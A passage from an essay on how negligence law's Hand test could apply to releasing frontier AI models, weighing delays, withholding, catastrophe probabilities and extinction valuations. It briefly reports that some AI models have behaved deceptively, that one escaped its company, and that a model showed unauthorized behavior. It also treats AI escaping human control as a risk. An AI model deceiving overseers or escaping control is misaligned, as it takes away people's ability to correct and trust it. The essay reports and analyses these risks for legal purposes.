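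Filters that block or divert dangerous requests impose a larger burden, because they make the model less useful to honest users every day. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, questions on some topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to hinder attackers may also leave an engineer who is trying to secure a hospital's computers with worse help.

Under staged access, a developer releases a model to selected users first and to everyone else later. Ramakrishnan gives the example of releasing a new model first to the organizations that run critical infrastructure, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted powerful recent models this way. The first users get the benefits at once, and the burden is the delay for everyone else.

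Delaying the whole release is an even larger burden, and two leading developers did it in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

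Anthropic followed in late November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model.

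Amodei called the delays "costly", but neither news report gives a sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the hundred people costs $1 million a year, and that a new model would be worth $20 billion a year more to the public than the older models people can use in the meantime. Six weeks of staff work would cost about $12 million. Releasing the model six weeks late would cost the public about $2.3 billion, two hundred times as much. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by about 1.2 percentage points, or the chance of extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, by 1 in 35 million.

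Never releasing a model denies the public all its benefits but doesn't necessarily remove all its risk. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites an Axios report in which Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Developers use their strongest models in their own research, and Ramakrishnan notes that some of these models have behaved deceptively and that one has escaped from its company and caused trouble outside. Thieves could also steal the weights. A developer might have to stop using the model internally, or never train it, to remove all the risk.

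### Ramakrishnan's three safety programs

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing among safety programs that cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. A catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening without a program. He uses the example to compare liability rules for a company with only $5 billion in assets, and doesn't apply the Hand test. The programs are alternatives, so the marginal Hand test compares each one with the next cheaper one.

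| Program | Total cost | Added cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected loss removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2% | $4 billion | none |
| Basic | $10 million | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $40 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $150 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $800 million |

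Every step easily passes the Hand test. Even the last one, which costs $150 million, removes $800 million of expected loss, so a developer that stops at the advanced program is negligent.

The comprehensive program still leaves an expected loss of $200 million, which only withholding the model would remove. A developer that withheld it would also save the $200 million cost of the program. Withholding therefore passes the test if the model's benefits are worth less than $400 million, or less than $200 million if the developer has already paid for the program. (This assumes that a court may treat the release itself as negligent, which scholars dispute.)

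Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives such a company a significant incentive to choose one of the two better programs, because either would improve its chance of escaping liability. His figures only partly support this. A company with $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so even with no program its expected liability is 2 percent of that, or $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $200 million to avoid losing $100 million.

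A company would pay $50 million for the advanced program if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because the basic program would cost it $60 million in total: $10 million for the program and $50 million in expected liability. But the Hand test requires the comprehensive program. A company that will be liable with either of the cheaper programs does best with the basic one, so in this case a court that applied the test exactly would get less care than a court that accepted the advanced program.

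### Whose costs count

The Hand test weighs burdens on society as a whole. Ramakrishnan cites the second Restatement of Torts, under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs what the law regards as the social utility of the defendant's conduct. Money a developer loses is a burden on society only if nobody else gains it.

Suppose that a three-month delay costs a developer $1 billion in profit, and that a rival earns $900 million of it by serving the same customers. The rival's model is slightly worse, which costs those customers $150 million. Society loses the $100 million of profit that nobody earned and the customers' $150 million, so B is $250 million. A court that relied on the developer's accounts would set B at $1 billion, four times the correct figure. If the allegation about GPT-4o is true, OpenAI gained a one-day lead over Google by testing less, and most of the value of such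 a lead is business taken from a competitor.

B must also include benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Ramakrishnan compares general-purpose models to the internet and the computer, whose makers collected only part of the value they created. He thinks this is a strong reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Suppose a release would produce $500 million in benefits and $300 million in expected harm, and the developer would collect $200 million of the benefits. The release is worth a net $200 million to society, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $100 million and would cancel it. Ramakrishnan suspects that something similar has driven useful vaccines off the market.

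Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should pay for benefits to others directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars this way. He considers excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause a badly aimed subsidy, justified only if full liability would destroy more benefit to others than it prevents in harm and no better tool exists. He thinks it is often desirable for liability to slow developers down.

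Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would leave the developer's smaller decisions unchanged. For example, a user might ask for code that is probably harmless but that a criminal could misuse. A strictly liable developer would pay for any harm from the misuse but earn nothing extra for providing the code, so it would train the model to refuse, however large the general subsidy. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would change the developer's decision, and Congress is unlikely to enact one.

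Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument as long as no such subsidy exists. But the dispute is about whether strict liability should replace negligence, and it doesn't affect what belongs in B. People lose the same amount by going without a benefit regardless of who pays for it, so a court applying the Hand test should count outside benefits whether or not the government has paid for them.

B includes only the benefits that the precaution would sacrifice, though, as with the barge's earnings. A developer that skipped a filter on questions about nerve agents can't defend itself by citing the value of medical diagnoses, because the filter would not have blocked them.

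### If a rival would release anyway

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because a competitor will soon release one like it. This prediction is often plausible. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match his company's newest model at hacking, and that Chinese models with published weights would do so within a year and a half.

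A rival's release, however, reduces the cost of withholding a model as well as the risk avoided. Suppose a model would do $12 billion of good and $18 billion of expected harm a year, with all the harm coming from misuse by criminals. With no competitors, withholding the model for a year costs $12 billion and avoids $18 billion of expected harm. If a rival releases an equivalent model after a month, honest users and criminals both wait only a month. Withholding then costs $1 billion and avoids $1.5 billion, so the Hand test still favors it. The $1 billion leaves out the business the developer loses over the other eleven months, because the rival gains that business.

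The argument can even work against the developer. A criminal can switch to a rival's model, but each new model may add its own chance of escaping human control. The rival's release gives the public most of the benefits, so the burden of withholding falls to about a month of benefits. That release does not make the developer's own model safer, so if the two models would fail independently, withholding still avoids nearly as much risk. The risk avoided shrinks only if the models are likely to fail together, or if the rival's model would probably cause the catastrophe by itself.

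A developer has a better case for releasing a well-guarded model if its rival is careless, since withholding it may send users to a badly guarded one. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument that once many models can help cyberattackers, publishing the weights of another might help defenders more, although he calls this an open question. In both cases the developer claims that its release lowers the total risk, and it would have to support that claim with evidence about the rival's safeguards or about who uses such models.

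Courts have been wary of the excuse that others would have done the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they carried no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Courts have also held people liable for starting a fire that joined another and burned down a house, even when the other fire alone would have destroyed it. If each defendant could avoid liability by blaming the other, neither would pay, and five developers with similar models could likewise each argue that the others would have released theirs anyway.

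The defense also depends on a company's forecast of what its competitors would do, and the company profits from that forecast. Rivals don't always rush to release what another company withholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back within about two months of each other in 2026. The law also tends not to hold a developer responsible when its rivals' reactions make matters worse. Weil gives an example in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them, and OpenAI, under pressure, takes less care and releases a system that does harm. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. If a developer isn't responsible for speeding up its rivals, it has a weak claim to credit for what they would have done without it.

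A government could apply a stronger version of the argument to AI development as a whole. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as rejecting a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wrote this in the essay that announced his company's six-week delay. He evidently thought that six weeks would not lose the lead, and a court could hold other developers to the same distinction between a short delay and a general pause.

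### Estimates of the cost of delay

The largest estimates assume that AI will eventually cure most disease and reverse aging. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching an AI far more capable than any human would be best for people alive today. He points out that 170,000 people die every day. Without the technology, he assumes, people have 40 more years to live on average. If it succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

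(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long the best delay would be.

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
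| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

These results follow from a test close to a marginal Hand test, measured in lives instead of dollars. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying of something else before a successful launch. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years at a constant death rate means a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to about 19 percent. Another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, while roughly the same share of people would die before a launch that would have saved them.

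The 2.5 percent annual death rate is too high for a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. Most people's risk of death comes late in life, and assuming a constant rate shifts much of that risk to earlier years. With the actual death rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk from AI had fallen to about 6 percent.

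The best length of delay depends just as much on other assumptions. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, it rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year. Bostrom says a wait of 50 years might make sense if ordinary medicine were about to slow aging dramatically. He counts only people who already exist, but notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best when future generations count too. A court that left unborn people out of the loss (L) would also have to leave them out of the burden (B).

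Earlier models gave some support to accepting substantial risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it called any such estimate very speculative. Bostrom reports that in a 2024 model by Jones, the acceptable risk was far higher when AI was also assumed to lower death rates. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. On Bostrom's account, older people have more to gain from an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

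Even Bostrom usually favors a pause of months or a few years once the system exists, because researchers learn fastest when they can study it directly. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In his model, testing works better than a fixed delay, because the developer launches soon if the tests go well and waits if they go badly. Testing also lowers the expected cost of the precaution. If the system has a 1 in 10 chance of failing the tests, and only a failure would trigger the six-week delay that forgoes $2.3 billion, the expected cost of that delay is $230 million.

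A developer might try to include Bostrom's daily deaths in B, but this would credit one release with the benefits of all future AI, just as a plaintiff might blame it for all the risk. At $10 million a life, six weeks of those deaths come to about $71 trillion, and a six-week delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,100 to justify that cost. If holding back one model for six weeks postponed the end of disease by an hour, the cost would be about $71 billion, and a reduction of 1 in 1.1 million would justify it. The developer would also have to prove the hour's delay, and experts have no better data on when AI will end disease than on when it will end humanity.

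## The argument that the test makes nearly every release negligent

If a court values extinction at $80 quadrillion, a plaintiff hardly seems to need a high probability. Even a minute chance of that loss could outweigh everything a model is worth, and almost any release would then be negligent. The argument runs:

1. Human extinction would be an enormous loss.
2. The chance that releasing a frontier model contributes to extinction is above zero.
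3. The right measure of a danger is its expected loss.
4. A developer can avoid the danger by not releasing the model.
5. Therefore almost any release fails the Hand test.

Critics of *Dennis* objected to the same reasoning when Hand applied it to speech. But if L is finite, a probability above zero isn't enough to establish negligence. It has to exceed the break-even probability, B divided by L. Only an infinite L would make every probability above zero sufficient. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) notes that one could argue the future of the entire planet has infinite value. A court that counts only people now alive, or discounts later generations, has a finite L and can divide B by it.

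### How small the probability could be

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reached a much larger figure than Posner's $600 trillion or the $80 quadrillion for everyone now alive. He valued a year of life at $129,090 and multiplied it by six billion people and what works out to about five billion years, for a total of $3.87 septillion, or nearly 4 followed by 24 zeros. He then argued that the loss might just as well be valued at zero, because American tort law pays no damages for death itself and nobody would be left to grieve. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis is little help in thinking about the end of the world.

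The table shows how likely extinction has to be before withholding a model is worth its cost, assuming that withholding would remove all the risk the release adds.

| Loss from extinction | Withholding costs $1 billion | Withholding costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| $3.87 septillion | 1 in 3.9 quadrillion | 1 in 39 trillion |

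A release with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would be negligent in three of these six cases. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks for a valuable model, but it is oddly strong for a trivial one, because the test allows less risk when a product does less good. Suppose a company sells a spelling checker that is worth $800,000 to the public. With extinction counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the company would have to withdraw the product if the chance that it somehow led to extinction were above 1 in 100 billion.

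Nobody can prove that a spelling checker's risk is below 1 in 100 billion, but that doesn't show it is higher. Physicists had the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. At that probability, the expected loss from even a $3.87 septillion catastrophe is far less than a trillionth of a cent, and Johnson would happily ignore a risk that small. But like Ord and colleagues, he worries that the calculation might be wrong, and puts the chance of that at roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

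That chance is only an upper bound on the risk, and Johnson warns against treating it as an estimate. People who did so would have to give up all leading-edge experiments and perhaps never leave the house. A plaintiff therefore needs some positive reason to think that the risk from this particular model is above the break-even probability. An expert might supply such a reason for a model that can help design a pathogen, but nobody could for the spelling checker.

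### Posner's inverse calculation

In *Catastrophe*, Posner used the same division in the opposite direction. His "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives roughly the probability that the spending implies. If a government declines to spend $100 million to eliminate a year's risk of a $600 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 1 in 6 million. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should think the government is spending too little.

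A plaintiff's lawyer could use this method when neither side can prove a probability. Suppose a developer refused a delay that would have cost the public $1 billion. With L at $80 quadrillion, the refusal was reasonable only if the delay would have lowered the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 80 million. The lawyer could ask the developer's executives what evidence they had that the reduction would be that small.

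But their refusal doesn't show that they believed the number. A company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion considered only its own money, it would refuse a delay costing it $1 billion whenever the delay lowered the risk by less than 1 in 500. A court can use the inverse calculation to work out how confident a careful developer would have needed to be, but not what this developer thought or what the risk was.

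Posner's main example of a scientific accident was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared might produce a strangelet. The Harvard Crimson reports his calculation as 600 expected deaths over a decade, equivalent to a 1 in 10 million chance of killing six billion people. If all those lives together are valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $60 million. If each life is valued at $7 million, the median for American workers, the expected loss is $4.2 billion, about twice the $2 billion that the newspaper gives as the collider's cost to Congress.

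Whether the collider was worth the risk depends on the value of its discoveries, for which its supporters had no figure. Advocates of particle physics often concede that it yields no financial return. According to Johnson, Posner saw that this apparent weakness protects them, because it "stumps people" who want to show that the costs exceed the benefits. An AI developer can't easily use this defense, because its model has paying customers and a price.

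A court could have reached almost any result using the physicists' published figures. Parson reports that a team at CERN calculated an upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year for the strangelet disaster. A team at Brookhaven gave 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, Brookhaven's two alternatives imply expected losses of $1.6 trillion and $160,000 a year. These were upper bounds, and most experts thought the disaster vanishingly unlikely on theoretical grounds. Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that weighing risks against benefits is useful only when there is some risk to weigh.

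### Losses with no upper limit

The premise that expected loss is the right measure also has a mathematical problem, because expected loss can be infinite even when every possible disaster has a finite cost. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, and so on. Each entry adds $10 million to the expected loss, so if the list never ends, the total has no limit. If the chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the later entries would add only $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would be about $11 million.

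The first list has what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that outcomes don't become rare quickly enough as they get worse. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails in novel disasters. Nobody has enough observations to know how widely the outcomes vary, so a forecast that accounts for this uncertainty has to give extreme outcomes more weight. Collecting more data doesn't entirely solve the problem. Weitzman combined the fat tail with the assumption that losing a dollar hurts more as people approach having nothing. In his model the expected harm then has no limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much is too much to spend on prevention. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

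William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem requires special conditions which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later paper, Nordhaus explained that the expected loss becomes infinite when the distribution has fat tails and there is no cap on what people can lose.

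In a negligence case, the way the court values the loss can set the cap. If the court counts only living people, the largest loss on the list is extinction, at $80 quadrillion. The list then has nine entries, starting with the $1 billion disaster, and the expected loss is $90 million, so a delay costing $1 billion would not be worthwhile.

Weitzman's warning still matters below the cap. Suppose the chance fell only fivefold each time the loss grew tenfold. Each entry would be worth about twice the one before. The total would be about $5 billion, with most of it in the last two entries, and might easily justify the $1 billion delay. A court would have to know how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows, for disasters that have never happened. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details, and he didn't consider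 the formal theorem the main point.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a simpler story about how expected value can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, invented it in 2007, and Bostrom published a well-known version two years later. A man with no weapon stops Pascal and asks for his wallet, promising to return the next day with something much more valuable. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the man raises his offer until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. Since the man can promise anything, somebody who maximizes expected value must eventually hand over the wallet.

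A cap on L stops a mugger from raising the stakes without limit, but he might not need to. Suppose a stranger tells a developer that its new model will end the world unless the developer buys his $1,000 charm. With L at $80 quadrillion, the Hand test favors buying the charm unless the chance that he is right is below 1 in 80 trillion. Few people could justify putting the chance that low, and if the developer paid, more strangers would make similar claims.

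Johnson had a similar fear about the collider suits. He wrote that frivolous objectors could manipulate judges like "marionettes" if judges stopped every experiment they couldn't understand. A court can answer the stranger by demanding a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, as the German court did in the collider case. Another stranger could also claim, with equal authority, that the charm itself would end the world. Without evidence favoring either stranger, a judge has no reason to think that buying the charm lowers the risk.

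This answer works only against claims that describe no mechanism for the harm. An expert who described a credible path to extinction and gave it a 1 in 50 million chance would meet the German court's requirement. The judge would still have to decide whether a chance that small should count.

### Whether to count very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton would let people ignore such a chance, because he would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His argument in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) relies partly on the St. Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected payout is infinite. Somebody who maximized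 expected winnings would pay everything they owned for one game, and would probably leave with a few dollars. Monton concludes that people who always maximize expected value will very probably, and needlessly, end up poor and close to death.

Masur's case for a threshold depended on people misjudging small probabilities. Monton's would apply even if they judged them perfectly.

The opposing view is called fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the claim that, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *u*, there is some value *U* large enough that a chance *p* of *U* is better than getting *u* for certain. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the unflattering name and argues that rejecting the view is worse than accepting it.

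One of his arguments is that people who reject fanaticism have to turn down attractive trades. Someone could swap a guaranteed good for a 99 percent chance of something ten times better, then repeat that kind of swap, each time keeping 99 percent of the remaining probability. Each swap looks attractive, but after about 1,375 of them, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in a million. Anyone who won't accept that result has to refuse a swap at some point. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar impasse in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call it reckless to accept the result and timid to refuse a swap, and they find both implausible for many kinds of goods. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

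Wilkinson also objects that ignoring small probabilities can make decisions absurdly sensitive to slight differences in probability. Suppose courts ignored any chance below 1 in 100 million. With L at $80 quadrillion, they would count an expected loss of about $808 million for a model with a 1 in 99 million chance of causing extinction, but none for a model with a 1 in 101 million chance. He argues further that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This happens, for example, if an extra good counts for less the more good the world has already contained. He also argues that they must often refuse a gamble they know they would accept if they learned more.

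These arguments have less force in a court that counts only people now alive, because they depend on values that can keep growing. If the swaps began with saving one life, the tenth would require saving ten billion people, which is more than are alive. Such a court would have to decide how to treat probabilities such as 1 in 80 million, but it could do so without settling the general dispute.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 in 80 million chance of death is worth 12.5 cents per person, which is not an extreme price. If a pollutant gave each of eight billion people an independent 1 in 80 million chance of dying, about a hundred would die, and few people would object to spending $1 billion to save them. A 1 in 80 million chance of extinction also comes to a hundred expected deaths, but extinction is so unlikely that spending $1 billion to remove the risk would almost certainly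 save nobody.

If the probability really is 1 in 80 million, a court has good reason to treat the two cases alike, because each person faces the same danger in both. Monton is right that someone who keeps betting on very unlikely outcomes will usually lose, but he gives no reason why a danger should matter less because everyone would die together.

But a court is unlikely to know that the probability is 1 in 80 million. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too imprecise to establish very small probabilities, and that this can sometimes justify rounding them to zero. This defense suits a court better than Monton's because it is about proof. It doesn't help every defendant, though. If the evidence about a model can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from 1 in 1,000, a court that rounded down to zero would be assuming the end of the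 range that favors the developer.

### Extinction risk on both sides

The premise that withholding a model avoids the danger may be false, because the model might have helped people prevent extinction, for example by detecting an engineered virus early. Hawking made an extreme claim of this kind about the Large Hadron Collider, which Johnson quotes him as calling "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out".

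Suppose that withholding a model for a year would forgo $5 billion of ordinary benefits and would avoid a 1 in 10 million chance that the model causes extinction. If extinction is valued as a loss of $80 quadrillion, avoiding that risk is worth $8 billion, so releasing the model would be negligent. Now suppose that without the model, the chance of extinction from other causes that year would be 1 in 20 million higher.

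| Effect of withholding for a year | Value |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk from the model avoided (1 in 10 million) | $8 billion gained |
| Extinction risk from other causes added (1 in 20 million) | $4 billion lost |
| Ordinary benefits forgone | $5 billion lost |
| Total | $1 billion lost |

The burden of withholding the release is now greater than the expected harm it would prevent, so the release is not negligent. This result holds whenever the risk added by waiting exceeds about 1 in 27 million.

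A larger L no longer necessarily helps the plaintiff. It does in this example, because releasing the model is still the greater danger to survival. If L were $240 quadrillion, withholding would be worth a net $7 billion. But if waiting added more risk than the release did, every increase in L would strengthen the case for releasing. A developer could then use nearly the same argument to show that nearly every delay is negligent. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* similarly objects that the precautionary principle, under which regulators should guard against unproven harms, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

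A developer would need evidence of the risk from waiting, just as the plaintiff needs evidence of the risk from release. For asteroids, the numbers exist. Parson reports that an asteroid ten kilometers across, which would kill most or all people, strikes about once every 50 to 100 million years. If it would kill everyone, ending that risk a year sooner would be worth between $800 million and $1.6 billion, but no single model is likely to end it sooner. Engineered pandemics are probably a greater danger, but a developer would have to show that its model would help defenders more than attackers, and that defenders would need it during the delay.

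### If the chance is 1 in 100

Judging a large risk doesn't require a theory of tiny probabilities. If extinction is valued as an $80 quadrillion loss, releasing a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing it has an expected loss of $800 trillion, or $6 trillion with Posner's lower figure. Either is far more than $100 billion, so the release would be negligent under the Hand test, and almost anyone would agree. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the expected loss at $80 quadrillion would be $800 million, and the test would not require withholding a model worth $1 billion.

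Finding nearly every release negligent is therefore a flaw in the test only if most releases are in fact very safe. If they aren't, the test gives the right result. People can agree completely about how to use expected loss and still disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is high or tiny. Cass Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) treats disasters that are very bad and not improbable as an ordinary case for cost-benefit analysis.

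The 1 in 100 would have to be the chance added by one release, not by AI as a whole. But even if many releases would contribute to the catastrophe, a court can't assume that each one is safe. If a thousand releases each added a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, the risk from each would be well above the break-even probability in the $80 quadrillion row, even if withholding each model cost $100 billion.

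Condemning them all would be expensive, however. A thousand precautions at $100 billion each would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. The figures for L and B are valid only while the sums are small relative to people's wealth. The American Economic Association describes research by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when several global catastrophes threaten at once, because each one changes how much people will pay to avoid the others. A court that considered releases one at a time could approve every precaution even if their combined cost were unaffordable.

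### When nobody knows the probability

The estimates may be so poor that a court can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Frank Knight distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks when regulators in that position should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

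He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is, you should take the second option, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

The choice is easy because it meets John Rawls's three conditions for using the rule. The chooser can't assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them. He cares very little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees. The alternatives have outcomes he could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which resembles Lord Reid's exclusion of far-fetched dangers.

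Many economists reject the whole approach. Milton Friedman thought we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to everything, since their choices reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often at least place a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent.

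With a range like that, the break-even probability may be enough. If withholding a model costs $1 billion and L is $80 quadrillion, a court needs to know only whether the chance is above 1 in 80 million. Experts who put it somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million disagree by a factor of a thousand, but all their estimates justify withholding. If their estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 billion, some fall above the break-even probability and some below, so the comparison can't show whether withholding is justified.

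For cases like the second, Sunstein thinks that avoiding the worst case makes most sense when it is much worse than the alternative's worst case, when neither option offers hugely greater gains, and when caution doesn't cause extremely large losses. A six-week delay for safety tests might meet these conditions, but never releasing a model that could cure diseases probably wouldn't. He warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He adds that a society facing many potential catastrophes could use up its resources on one and have none left for harms that were almost certain to happen.

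The rule also fails if both options could end in extinction. Maximin compares worst cases without regard to their probability, so once a developer shows a realistic way for delay to lead to extinction, the two worst cases are equally bad. The rule then gives no reason to prefer either option, even if extinction is a thousand times more likely under one than the other.

Sunstein wrote for regulators, and a court would find his rule harder to use because a plaintiff has to prove that the developer was careless. Under maximin, the plaintiff would not have to prove the probability of harm, which is usually the weakest part of the case. But courts already do something similar when a precaution imposes no burden, as in *Wagon Mound*, and they could extend that reasoning to precautions that impose only a small one, such as another week of tests for a model with no urgent use.

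Sunstein writes that decision theory can't settle the hardest cases and somebody has to use judgment. In those cases, he would accept strong protective measures even if some turned out to be unnecessary. A regulator can adopt that policy openly and apply it to every developer before a release. But a jury that followed it would be finding one company negligent, after the event, for releasing a model when nobody could have said how dangerous it was.

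## The argument that the test makes almost no release negligent

Other critics make the opposite charge. They fear that a careful developer could release a very dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm it did. Weil argues this in "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", a manuscript of July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. The argument runs:

1. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and didn't.
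2. Some failures of frontier models come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so nobody can name such a precaution for them.
3. Not releasing the model would have prevented these failures, but courts review how carefully a defendant carried on an activity, not the decision to carry it on.
4. Therefore a developer that takes every known precaution is not liable for the residual risk, however large it is.

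In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a developer that does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model. Somebody then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

### Care level and activity level

The third premise relies on economists' distinction between care level (how carefully someone does a thing) and activity level (whether they do it, and how much). Ramakrishnan explains it with the standard example of driving, citing the economist Steven Shavell. A truck driver on his way to the grocery store takes a much longer route because it is slightly prettier. He drives carefully, but the extra miles still put pedestrians at risk. Hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing the longer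 route.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detour is worth 60 cents to the driver and imposes an expected loss of $1 on pedestrians however carefully he drives. Under negligence law he can take the detour without paying for that loss. Under strict liability he would expect to pay $1, so he would take the short route. The Hand test would give the same result as strict liability if a court treated the short route as an untaken precaution, because giving up the detour costs 60 cents and prevents $1 of expected loss. Nothing in the formula excludes activity levels, but courts decline to apply it to them.

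Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes the same habit in a case about an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system when so little is known about how to control it.

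### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about both the distinction and the law. The same decision can often count as either kind of choice. Releasing a model with a large residual risk could be described as releasing too much, or as taking too little care in the business of developing and releasing models. He finds the second description more natural.

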